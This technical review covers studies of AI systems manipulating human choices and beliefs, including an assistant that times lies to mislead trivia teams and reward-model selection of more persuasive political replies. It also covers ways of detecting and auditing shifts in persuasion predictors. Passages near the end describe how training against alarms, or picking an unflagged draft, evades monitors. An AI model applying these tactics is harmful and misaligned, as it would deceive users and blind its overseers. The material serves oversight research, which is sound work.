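Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the loss may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who played against the adversary. Selection could also explain part of it, because they trained the adversary with 18 combinations of settings, tested each at nine points during training, and kept the version that did best against the model. Choosing the best of 162 versions this way favours those that exploit quirks of the model. The adversary may also have led the model into situations that never arose in normal play. Dezfouli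 and colleagues acknowledge this risk and kept the networks small to reduce it. The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed.

The go/no-go result may understate the adversary's effect. Dezfouli and colleagues analysed only people who made fewer than 32 errors, both with and without the adversary, so they excluded anyone whom the adversary pushed to 32 or more.

### Testing an adversary on the wrong model

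Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula that raises or lowers the estimated value of an option after each reward. With this adversary, Q-learning chose the target 73.4 percent of the time. The network fitted to people chose it only 58.1 percent of the time with the same adversary, compared with 76.4 percent with the adversary trained on that network. A manipulator with the wrong theory of how people learn would therefore lose about two thirds of the effect, at least on the simulated players.

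The reverse comparison is more worrying for anyone enforcing a limit on influence. The adversary trained on human data got the Q-learning formula to choose the target 55.2 percent of the time, but it got real people to choose it 70 percent of the time. An auditor who used Q-learning to represent people would have forecast an effect of about 5 percentage points over the 50 percent baseline, when the true effect was 20. The formula described learning from rewards reasonably well, but the adversary exploited human habits that the formula left out.

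The networks fitted to people did much better partly because the games are small and closed. The trustee has only five possible repayments, and the training data came from people who faced repayments chosen at random. Every repayment the adversary could make was therefore common in that data, even if the exact sequence was new. The go/no-go training data also came from random orders, so it covers single moves and short sequences well, and these are probably what players mostly respond to. Nobody can collect equivalent data for persuasion, because almost all random sequences of words are meaningless. A developer can randomize instructions or topics, but a system that searches freely can still write replies unlike any produced under those instructions.

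### Deceiving a team

Trivia games come a little closer to persuasion, because the system influences people by giving them false answers. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied 25 teams of three university students who played 25 rounds with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered a question individually and saw the assistant's answer. They then discussed the question and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right.

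For ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75 percent of the time. In each of the other 15, a planning program decided whether the assistant should lie, based on a model of how the team's trust would change. If the program chose lying, the assistant backed the most accurate student's answer whenever that student was wrong.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust, a formula based on how often each player had been right or wrong and a neural network that used results from the last five rounds. The attack significantly reduced the scores of 13 teams when it used the neural network (p < 0.01), but the reduction for 12 other teams was not statistically significant when it used the formula (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). The neural network was also better at predicting how students would divide their points, while the formula had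 a larger error than assuming equal shares.

This fits the idea that a more accurate model of people makes manipulation more effective, but the two attacks differed in other ways. With the formula, the program planned the whole game and tried to maximize the damage relative to a team without the assistant. With the neural network, it planned five rounds ahead and tried to minimize the score. The experiment also had no teams whose assistant stayed honest for all 25 rounds or lied at random, so some of the harm may have come from the lies themselves rather than their timing.

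The students saw the correct answer after every round, and they gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated. The network predicted this decline with only a slight bias. Musaffar and colleagues note that their method needs accurate information about who was right, so it suits games with immediate feedback. In a political conversation, neither the user nor the model of the user would have that information.

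### General predictors and the games they play

All of these models learned from data on people doing the task that the adversary would later control. A general predictor such as Centaur would spare a developer from collecting such data, but an adversary trained against Centaur would learn from the choices Centaur generates. As in a simulated conversation, early mistakes can carry over into later choices.

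In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After 50 choices, the odds were reversed. The paper reports that Centaur's behaviour did not match people's. In some of the 32 runs, it kept switching between the options, seemingly at random. An adversary trained against such a player could learn to exploit this randomness, but that strategy would be useless against a person who notices which option is rewarded more often.

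### An audit for steered choices

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues studied what manipulation changes in the player, using two of the same games, the two-option task and go/no-go. They replaced the usual recurrent network with one that has only four internal units, which is small enough to analyse directly. They then looked for its fixed points, the values at which a player's preference would settle if the same event kept repeating.

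In the two-option task, the fixed point after one option repeatedly gave no reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these are log-odds, as the units suggest, the probability rose from 44 to 75 percent. The fixed points after a reward did not change significantly (p = 0.396). This pattern fits how the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment worked. It saved rewards by giving them for the target only some of the time, so it depended on players continuing to choose the target when it gave no reward.

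George and colleagues describe the adversary as reshaping the whole pattern of a player's responses in one abstract, but conclude in another with the same title that it changes only specific parts. The results for the two-option task support the narrower description, since the responses to rewards stayed the same.

George and colleagues propose an audit based on this finding. An auditor would fit the small network to each user's recorded choices, calculate the fixed point for an unrewarded choice, and flag users whose value falls outside the normal range. They also report that a user's fixed point before any manipulation predicts how susceptible they will be to it (r = −0.60), so an auditor could identify people at risk in advance.

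That prediction may be less useful than it sounds. Each additional unit in the starting value went with 0.86 units less susceptibility. If susceptibility means the change in the fixed point, a slope of −1 would mean that everyone ended up at the same value wherever they began. Since −0.86 is close to −1, the starting value would predict how far a person moves but predict little about where they end up.

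The audit also needs a long record of simple choices, each followed by a known reward. A shopping or gaming app might have such records, but a conversation has no fixed set of options and no agreed reward. An app that cut its discounts for ordinary business reasons might shift the same fixed point, so an auditor would need to know how much that point moves when nobody is trying to manipulate users.

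### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

The best test with real persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' British political experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment to create a reward model, which scores candidate replies by the belief change they are predicted to cause. They cut each conversation off after every turn so that the model learned to predict the final belief change from a conversation still in progress. To keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the belief scores, they also trained it to predict the user's next reply, whether the user would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how the user would rate the conversation.

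At each turn, a language model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the user received the one with the highest score.

| Persuading models | Effect without selection (pp) | Change with selection (pp) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama models, second experiment | 7.3 | +2.32 | < 0.001 |
| Frontier models, second experiment | 9.8 (average over both experiments) | −0.08 | 0.864 |
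| Frontier models, third experiment | 9.8 (average over both experiments) | +0.80 | < 0.001 |

Selection made the open models almost a third more persuasive. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 to about 9 pp, roughly the level of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect (+0.26 pp, p = 0.230). For frontier models, the average gain from selection across both experiments was only 0.63 pp.

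Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that frontier models gain less because their replies are more alike, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from. Another possibility is that the reward model was less accurate on their replies. Its training conversations came from GPT-4o and various Llama and Qwen models, but not from GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, whose replies it later scored.

The gains alone can't separate the reward model's accuracy from how much the candidate replies vary in their effects. As a rough calculation, suppose the true effects of the candidate replies at one turn have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the reward model's scores. If both are normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring of 12 replies adds about 1.63·r·s per turn. If the gains from seven turns add up, a total of 2.32 pp means that r·s is about 0.20 pp. The same calculation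 gives about 0.06 pp for the frontier models in the third experiment, with 20 candidates. The lower figure could reflect a less accurate reward model (lower r), less varied effects (lower s), or both.

The two explanations have different consequences for a limit on influence. If s is small, the system has few stronger replies to find, so the predictor misses little. If r is small, much more persuasive replies may exist among the candidates, and a system trained on real outcomes could find them even though the predictor can't.

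The reward model seems to have learned to do more than count facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that selection added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation for the open models. At the 0.30 percentage points per claim they estimated across instructions, the added claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may come from which facts the reply used, how well it answered the user, or something else that counting claims doesn't measure. Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nothing in the training rewarded inaccuracy.

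People can also respond to a more forceful persuader by leaving. In the second experiment, 4.1 percent of those assigned to frontier models dropped out before the final questions when the reward model chose the replies, compared with 2.8 percent otherwise (p = 0.025). The difference was smaller and not significant in the third experiment. The main results held when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assumed that people who left had not changed their minds. Still, optimizing a system for belief change only among those who stay does not penalize it for driving others away.

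These experiments are good evidence that a predictor remains somewhat informative when a system uses it to select replies, if it was trained on the same kind of conversation. They don't show that its forecasts were the right size, because selection depends only on how it ranks the replies. They also provide little evidence about Centaur or Socrates, which were trained on choices and survey answers.

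### Stronger selection

Choosing one of 12 replies is weak optimization compared with training a system for thousands of steps to raise a reward model's score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think their result is probably a lower bound, because all the candidates at a turn followed the same instructions. Candidates with different instructions, such as to tell a story or to list facts, would have varied more. But stronger selection doesn't necessarily produce more persuasion, because it also favours replies that the reward model overrates.

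Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model represent human judges and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. As they selected more strongly for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's rating rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell. For best-of-n selection, they described the true gain as

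d(α − β·d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection moves the replies from what the system would normally write, α is how fast the true rating rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors offset that rise.

A rare but serious flaw in the predictor can produce such a fall, which doesn't happen in the earlier best-of-12 example because the errors there follow a bell curve and don't depend on the true effect. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains something the predictor badly misjudges, such as an invented statistic. The predictor forecasts that this reply will move people 20 pp more than the average reply, but the reply actually moves them 5 pp less. All other replies are as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 2 pp for the true effects and 3 pp for the errors.

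| Candidate replies | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average forecast for the chosen reply (pp) | Average true effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16.9 | −1.8 |

With 12 candidate replies, the flaw lowers the true effect by less than 0.1 percentage points, so no realistic experiment would detect it. With 1,000, it makes the chosen reply worse than an average one. A successful test with few candidates therefore can't rule out a flaw that makes the predictor choose poorly among many.

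The published persuasion results fit very different curves, because each group of models was tested with only one number of candidates and a single gain can't determine both α and β. The gain of 2.32 pp with 12 candidates fits α = 2 and β = 0.12, with which choosing among 1,000 replies per turn would add about 4.2 pp. It also fits α = 3 and β = 0.92, with which the gain would peak at about 2.5 pp with roughly 40 candidates and fall to 1.9 pp with 1,000. The third experiment used 20 candidates but different persuading models, so its result isn't another point on the same curve.

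People may not follow this formula at all. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a program that rated every reply by the same standard. But a person who becomes suspicious of one reply may resist all the later ones, which could make the fall steeper. Belief scales also end at 100, so gains must eventually level off even if the predictor makes no mistakes.

The other obstacle is the number of participants needed. Gao and colleagues could query their artificial judge as often as they liked, but every point on a curve for human belief change needs its own group of people. The standard errors in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' third experiment imply that final attitudes vary with a standard deviation of about 14 points, after adjusting for initial attitudes. With that much variation, comparing two strengths of selection to within 0.5 pp takes about 6,000 people in each group. Six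 strengths would take about 36,000 people, nearly half as many as took part in all three experiments, and the resulting curve would describe only one persuading model and one reward model.

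## Detecting shift without new human data

Measuring a system's effect on real people takes a control group and often thousands of participants, so an operator will want an easier way to tell when a predictor has become unreliable. Several methods need only the predictor, its old data and the system's new conversations. Most measure how much the new conversations differ from the old data, and one measures how much several predictors disagree. None measures the predictor's error, so an alarm is useful only if whatever triggers it tends to accompany large errors.

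### Distance from the training data

The simplest method measures how far a new message is from the old ones. A language model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The operator calculates the mean μ of the old embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new message with embedding z is

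d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The safety filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this formula and flags any input whose distance exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, a message's length and its count of factual claims. The old messages average 200 words and 5 claims, with standard deviations of 50 words and 2 claims. A new message with 300 words and 11 claims is 2 standard deviations above the mean in length and 3 in claims. If length and claims are uncorrelated, d = √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. If their correlation is 0.8, d is about 3.1, because longer messages usually contain more claims.

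A single mean is a poor summary of varied data. If a survey archive contains short headlines and long moral stories but nothing in between, a medium-length text would be close to the mean even though it resembles nothing in the archive. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the new text to the k-th closest text in the archive, such as the tenth.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared such scores on news, social media posts and scientific publications, using 33 kinds of embedding. The choice of embedding strongly affected performance, and detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours. This suggests that an operator should put more effort into choosing the embedding than the detector. A detector whose embedding captures a message's topic but not its appeals to guilt would miss a shift towards that technique.

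Benchmarks suggest that these scores are too crude for judging single messages. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested them on toxic text. The nearest-neighbour score ranked a toxic text as more unusual than an ordinary one about 80 to 84 percent of the time. But with thresholds set to catch 95 percent of the toxic texts, the methods tested typically also flagged more than 80 percent of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if one message in 100 were toxic, about one flagged message in 84 would be toxic.

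When a distance score raises an alarm, the message differs from the old ones in the chosen features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is not the same as coming from a different source, because a familiar source also produces some distant messages and a new source can produce close ones.

### Classifiers that distinguish old messages from new ones

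An operator can detect smaller changes by testing a whole batch of messages together. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old messages from new ones, a method that Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested on images in *Failing Loudly* (2018). It has three steps:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new messages and split each group in half.
2. Train the classifier on one half of each group.
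3. Count its correct answers on the other halves.

If the old and new messages come from the same source, the classifier can only guess, so its number of correct answers on N messages follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of one half. With N = 200, it would average 100 correct answers and have less than a 1 percent chance of getting 118 or more. A score of 118 is good evidence that the batches differ in some way. The operator can then read the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what has changed.

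Rabanser and colleagues also tested a method that requires no new classifier. They compared the original model's outputs on old and new images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Z = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|,

where F(v) is the share of outputs that are at most v. For a persuasion predictor, the outputs would be its forecasts. If 30 percent of the old forecasts and 55 percent of the new ones are at most 2 pp, Z is at least 0.25. The table gives the share of simulated image shifts that each method detected.

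| New images | Old-versus-new classifier | Original model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 79% |

The classifier needs data for its own training, so it does badly with small batches. These figures depend on the mix of shifts tested, which included some barely visible noise, and may not apply to text. Comparing outputs would also work less well for a system that sends only messages with forecasts below a limit, because the limit itself would change the distribution of forecasts and trigger an alarm even if the forecasts were accurate.

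*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test for text that pools the old and new messages and measures the share of old messages whose nearest neighbour is also old. If 900 old and 100 new messages come from the same source, that share should be about 90 percent. A much higher share means that the old and new messages form separate groups. The test was competitive with other methods at detecting AI-written text.

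If an operator uses a ready-made detector of AI text instead of training a classifier on each batch, the detector could miss text from a persuader newer than the one it was trained on. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that detectors that did very well on the benchmark they were trained on became less accurate on new topics and on benchmarks built with different text generators. Training on several benchmarks at once didn't fully solve the problem.

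### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of predictors that a developer trains for the same task, for example from different random starting points or on different random samples of the data. The operator runs all m predictors on the new message and calculates the variance of their forecasts,

s² = (1/m) Σ (f_k − f̄)²,

where f_k is one predictor's forecast and f̄ is the average. An alarm, such as s exceeding 99 percent of the values on old messages, means that the old data don't settle what the forecast should be. Predictors that fit the same records equally well have extended them to the new message in different ways.

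The weakness of this method follows from an identity. If τ is the true effect, then

(1/m) Σ (f_k − τ)² = (f̄ − τ)² + s².

The average squared error of the predictors equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement, s². Without new human data, an operator can calculate only s². Suppose five predictors forecast effects of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 pp for a conversation that moves people by 10 pp. Their average squared error is 9.4, of which disagreement contributes 0.4. The other 9 is the square of the 3 pp error in their average forecast, which they share perhaps because they all learned from static messages.

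In the lottery example from Andrews and colleagues, every decision tree makes the same $8 error, so an ensemble of trees would agree perfectly. Training each predictor on a different source of data should help. The networks that Thomas and colleagues trained separately on laboratory and online choices often disagreed on the same gambles, a correct sign that the two groups of people responded differently. But if all the available data are gambles and survey texts, the predictors may still all make the same mistake about conversations.

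Disagreement can also be high on familiar material if the old records are noisy. Li and colleagues criticize uncertainty-based detectors in general for treating uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. They found that better estimates of a model's epistemic uncertainty do not fix this problem.

### Conformal p-values

A distance of 3.6 or a disagreement of 2 pp has no obvious meaning on its own. A conformal p-value gives it one by ranking the new message among n reference messages that the developer kept out of training. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the calculation, which works with any score of unusualness. In its simplest form,

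p = (1 + number of reference messages at least as unusual as the new one)/(n + 1).

If 9 of 999 reference messages are at least as unusual as the new one, p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. The added 1s count the new message itself. If all 1,000 messages are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1 percent chance of being among the ten most unusual. This holds for any score, but a poor score will rarely give small p-values to messages that are new in kind.

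An alarm at p = 0.01 means that a message this unusual would appear at most 1 percent of the time if nothing had changed. It doesn't mean that the message has a 99 percent chance of being a new kind of message, or that its forecast has a 99 percent chance of being wrong. With 999 reference messages, p can't be below 0.001, so a message slightly more unusual than all of them gets the same value as one that is completely different.

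At this threshold, a system that sends 100,000 messages a day would trigger about 1,000 false alarms daily even if nothing had changed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that an operator can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged messages that are ordinary. They also note that p-values for different new messages depend on one another because they use the same reference set. If the reference messages happen to be unusually plain, many ordinary messages will get small p-values at once.

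### Running tests

An operator who applies an ordinary 5 percent test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Over 100 days of independent tests, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. A running test keeps the probability of any false alarm low, however long it continues. It measures the evidence for a shift as the winnings of a gambler who bets that something has changed.

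The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the p-value of each new message. One of the bets that Prinster and colleagues use pays off when p-values are small. It multiplies the stake by

1 + (0.5 − p) = 1.5 − p.

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then 1, so the bet is fair. After a shift towards unusual messages, the stake grows. If every message has p = 0.1, each one multiplies the stake by 1.4, and the stake passes 20 after nine messages. If every message has p = 0.4, it passes 20 after 32 messages.

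The operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, which rarely happens by chance. Fair bets keep the average stake at 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the stake reached 20 with a probability above 5 percent, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. So if nothing has changed, the stake stays below 20 forever with a probability of at least 95 percent.

The operator also has to choose the reference set. If the operator adds each new message to it, those that arrive after a shift soon make later ones look ordinary, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes. A fixed reference set avoids this problem, but any chance quirk in it biases every p-value, so the stake can grow even when nothing has changed.

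*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a fixed reference set and charges the gambler a fee on each bet to cover this error. The fee depends on how far a message's rank in the reference set could be from its rank in the whole source. With 1,000 reference messages and 95 percent confidence, the standard bound on this error is √(ln(2/0.05)/2000) ≈ 0.043. A gambler who always makes the same bet can therefore expect to profit only if the average p-value falls below about 0.457 or rises above about 0.543. Because the bound has up to a 5 percent chance of failing, the overall limit on false alarms rises from 5 to just under 10 percent.

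A gambler who has paid fees for months must win them back before an alarm is possible, so late shifts take longer to detect. Liu and colleagues reduce the delay by dividing the initial stake among many gamblers who start betting at different times. They tested this on a stream of 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, their method typically raised an alarm after 51 corrupted photographs, compared with 245 for an earlier method. They didn't test it on text, and they note that detection depends on whether the shift changes the scores.

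Conversations also violate the assumptions behind these tests because, unlike separate photographs, messages from one conversation share a topic and a user. One unusual conversation with seven messages can therefore produce seven small p-values in a row. Calculating one score per conversation would reduce false alarms from this cause but delay each alarm.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal methods can also bound the predictor's error, which an effect-based specification requires. The operator needs old messages that have measured effects and that the developer didn't use for training. For each message, the operator subtracts the forecast from the measured effect, then chooses a value e at least as large as 95 percent of these differences, with a small allowance for the new message. If nothing has changed, a new message's effect will exceed its forecast by no more than e at least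 95 percent of the time.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend this method to a covariate shift, in which the messages change but people's responses to a given message don't. They give old message i a share of the total weight equal to

w(x_i)/(Σ w(x_j) + w(x)),

where w is the importance weight, x is the new message and the sum covers all the old ones. The new message's own share, w(x)/(Σ w(x_j) + w(x)), counts as an infinitely large error because its effect is unknown. The bound e is the smallest value that covers 95 percent of the total weight.

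In the charity example, 10 percent of the old appeals and 80 percent of the new ones are long and factual. Suppose that the forecast is more than 3 pp too low for 2 percent of the short appeals and 30 percent of the factual ones. This happens for 4.8 percent of the old appeals overall, so 3 pp seems to be a valid 95 percent bound. But the bound would fail for 24.4 percent of the new appeals. Weighting corrects this by giving the factual appeals their new share of 80 percent, which produces a larger e.

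Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal ranges, set to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, did so 90.2 percent of the time without a shift and 82.2 percent with one. Under the shift, weighting raised the rate to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated weights. To estimate the weights, they used a classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones and gave each case a weight of q/(1 − q), where q is the classifier's probability that the case is new. The data had only five features, so the weights were much easier to estimate than they would be for conversations.

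The method's bound becomes useless when overlap between old and new appeals is poor. If only 1 percent of 999 old appeals are factual, each factual appeal has a weight of about 80 and the weights add up to about 1,000. A new factual appeal then has 80/1,080 ≈ 7.4 percent of the total weight. Because this is more than 5 percent, the 95 percent bound is infinite, and a safety check based on it would have to block the message. Blocking is inconvenient, but safer than relying on a small bound that the data don't support.

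With no overlap, a good classifier gives a new message a probability of q = 1 of being new, so the message's weight is infinite. In the wing experiment, one type of classifier gave probabilities of exactly 1 in about 2 percent of cases, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. If a classifier separated 999 survey texts perfectly from AI conversations, this rule would give each conversation a weight of 99 and each survey text a weight of about 0.01. A new conversation would then have about 91 percent of the total weight, so the 95 percent bound would still be infinite.

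### Alarms and the size of the error

If a predictor was trained on gambles, practically every conversation in which an AI system tries to persuade someone will trigger an alarm. The alarm is correct, but it doesn't help the operator decide which forecasts to trust. If 99 percent of conversations trigger it whether the forecast is good or bad, an alarm doesn't change the odds that the forecast is bad. These methods would be more useful with a reference set of AI conversations for which researchers had already measured the predictor's error. An alarm would then mean that a conversation differed from those for which the predictor's error is known.

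Even then, the size of a shift is an unreliable guide to the loss of accuracy. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied 192 shifts among real prompts from WildChat. They trained small language models on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a model whose training data included the test setting. The table also gives the similarity of the two sets of prompts on the MAUVE scale, where 1 means they are alike. Random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96.

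| What changed | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Time period | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts from different user groups were far more alike than prompts from different regions, but the models lost almost equally often in both cases. An operator who ranked these shifts by size would have considered a new user group the least worrying. The models lost less often when the shift was over time, but this result is harder to interpret because the rival model had also trained on the earlier prompts, which made the two models more alike. As the time gap grew, prompts became less similar and the models lost more often, so size may be informative among shifts of the same kind. These results all concern the quality of a chatbot's answers, and forecasts of persuasion might behave differently.

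Seegmiller and Preum also calculated perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, but it barely distinguished the shifted prompts from random samples. They suggest that the models' original training had covered so much text that little new text would have high perplexity. Perplexity may therefore be a poor way to detect shift when the predictor, like Centaur, began as a general language model.

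Harmless shifts can also trigger alarms, and with enough data, a test will detect differences that have no practical importance. Rabanser and colleagues detected a clear difference between photographs of objects taken from different angles, but the image classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. Their tests also flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, partly because people had written the sixes differently.

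### Changed responses and optimized messages

No test based only on inputs can detect a pure concept shift. In such a shift p_new(x) = p_old(x), so every score calculated from x has the same distribution before and after the change. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5 percent of the time, whether people's responses have stayed the same or reversed. For example, a test run only on an AI advisor's messages would not detect the loss of trust that Jones and colleagues measured.

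Users' replies provide some indirect evidence. Users who have lost trust might send shorter replies or dispute more claims, and an operator could monitor this without asking anyone about their beliefs. But a change in replies doesn't show how far beliefs have moved, and users who become more trusting may also write less.

Optimization can also defeat these methods, since different messages can have the same features. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their approach isn't meant as a defence against deliberate attacks. If a developer trains a system to persuade people and penalizes it for triggering alarms, the training will favour persuasive messages whose features look ordinary. Modzelewski and colleagues found that language models can already make persuasion harder for other models to recognize.

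Weighted conformal prediction has a similar problem. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard version assumes new inputs don't depend on the particular data used to build the predictor. A system that searches for messages with a low forecast violates this assumption, because the forecasts depend on those data.

A system can evade a monitor without being trained to do so. Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of a system's replies, and the operator's software drafts 12 replies and sends one that isn't flagged. If the flags are independent, at least one of the 12 will pass about 93 percent of the time. Alarms could then be rare even though the monitor flags most of what the system writes. The operator can keep the problem visible by recording the flags on all drafts, including unsent ones.

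## Detecting lost accuracy with new human data

Tests on a system's inputs can detect a change, but only people's responses show whether the forecasts are still right. An operator can collect those responses in an audit, a randomized experiment that compares the measured effect of the system's conversations with the forecasts.

### Comparing forecasts with measured effects

A basic audit has four steps:

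1. The operator freezes the predictor and registers its forecasts before anyone takes part.
2. A random draw assigns each participant to a conversation with the AI system or to a control conversation.
3. Participants rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.
4. The operator subtracts the control group's average change from the treated group's and compares the result with the forecast.

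Registration stops the operator from picking whichever predictor fits the results. It also keeps those results out of the predictor's training text. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this kind of preregistered prospective validation to simulated survey respondents.

The control group should also talk to an AI, so that persuasion is the only difference between the groups. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants used the same chat interface to discuss neutral topics such as recycling or antibiotics.

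The operator has to make each forecast before the conversation starts. A forecast based on the finished transcript also uses the user's replies, which can partly reveal a change of mind, as when someone writes "good point" twice. That forecast may look accurate, but it comes too late to block the conversation.

With several kinds of conversation, the operator can fit a straight line:

measured effect = a + b × forecast.

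A calibrated predictor has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If a = 3 and b = 1, every forecast is 3 pp too low, which could happen if the predictor learned from static messages and ignores the extra effect of conversation. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, the forecasts are twice the true effects, as GPT-4's were in survey experiments. A slope of 2 is more dangerous, because the forecasts are then half the true effects and the most persuasive conversations are underestimated the most. With a slope near 0, the forecasts don't help tell persuasive conversations from unpersuasive ones.

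The slope can be estimated precisely only if the forecasts vary widely. Suppose an audit has two treated groups of 250 people, and final beliefs have a standard deviation of 12 points after adjusting for initial beliefs. If the forecasts for the two groups are 2 and 8 pp, the 95 percent interval is the estimated slope ± about 0.35. If they are 4 and 6 pp, it is ± about 1.05, so the audit could hardly distinguish a perfect predictor, with a slope of 1, from a useless one, with a slope of 0.

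The scatter around the line combines the predictor's errors with sampling noise. Suppose the audit covers 20 kinds of conversation, with 100 treated and 100 control participants for each, and the gaps between forecast and measured effect have a standard deviation of 2.5 pp. Sampling noise alone would produce about 1.7 pp, so the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of about √(2.5² − 1.7²) ≈ 1.8 pp.

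Personalized conversations never repeat, so they have no group average to compare with a forecast. The operator can instead fit one equation to all participants,

final belief = c + d·(initial belief) + g·f + T·(a + b·f) + error,

where f is the forecast for that person and T is 1 for people who talked to the system and 0 for the control group. The numbers a and b have the same meaning as before. Control participants need forecasts too, because people with high forecasts may differ from others even without the conversation.

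An average error near zero can hide large errors that cancel out, so the operator should also compare errors by topic and by type of person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across ten policy issues. The lead varied significantly with only two of 14 participant characteristics, initial attitude and knowledge of the issue. These results suggest checking topic, initial attitude and knowledge before age or gender, although they describe the AI's lead over humans and not a predictor's errors.

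The operator can find the turn at which a forecast goes wrong by asking participants to report their beliefs after every message, as PersuasionTrace does. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and may encourage them to keep their answers stable. The operator could check for this by asking a random half of the participants only at the end. If their final beliefs differ from those of the other half, the questions have affected the result.

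### How many people an audit needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest error the audit must detect. If answers have a standard deviation σ and the error is δ, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

people. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a real error of size δ. For σ = 20 and δ = 3 pp, n is about 700.

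Adjusting for initial beliefs reduces this number because they explain much of the variation in final beliefs. If initial and final beliefs have a correlation of r, the operator can multiply n by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, that leaves about 250 people per group. This may be slightly optimistic, because the British political experiments imply a standard deviation of about 14 points after adjusting for initial attitudes, which would require about 340.

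The table gives the total number of participants in both groups.

| What the audit must detect | Final answers only | With initial answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| An average error of 3 pp | 1,400 | 500 |
| An average error of 1.5 pp | 5,600 | 2,000 |
| An error of 3 pp in each of ten subgroups | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| The same, with a 5 percent chance of any false alarm | 23,700 | 8,500 |
| An error of 3 pp for each of 1,024 kinds of people | 1.4 million | 510,000 |

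Ten subgroups need the stricter test because ten separate tests at the 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The largest measured error will also be exaggerated. With 250 people per group and a perfect predictor, the largest of ten measured underestimates would still average about 1.7 pp. An operator who finds one bad subgroup should therefore test it again on new people before concluding much.

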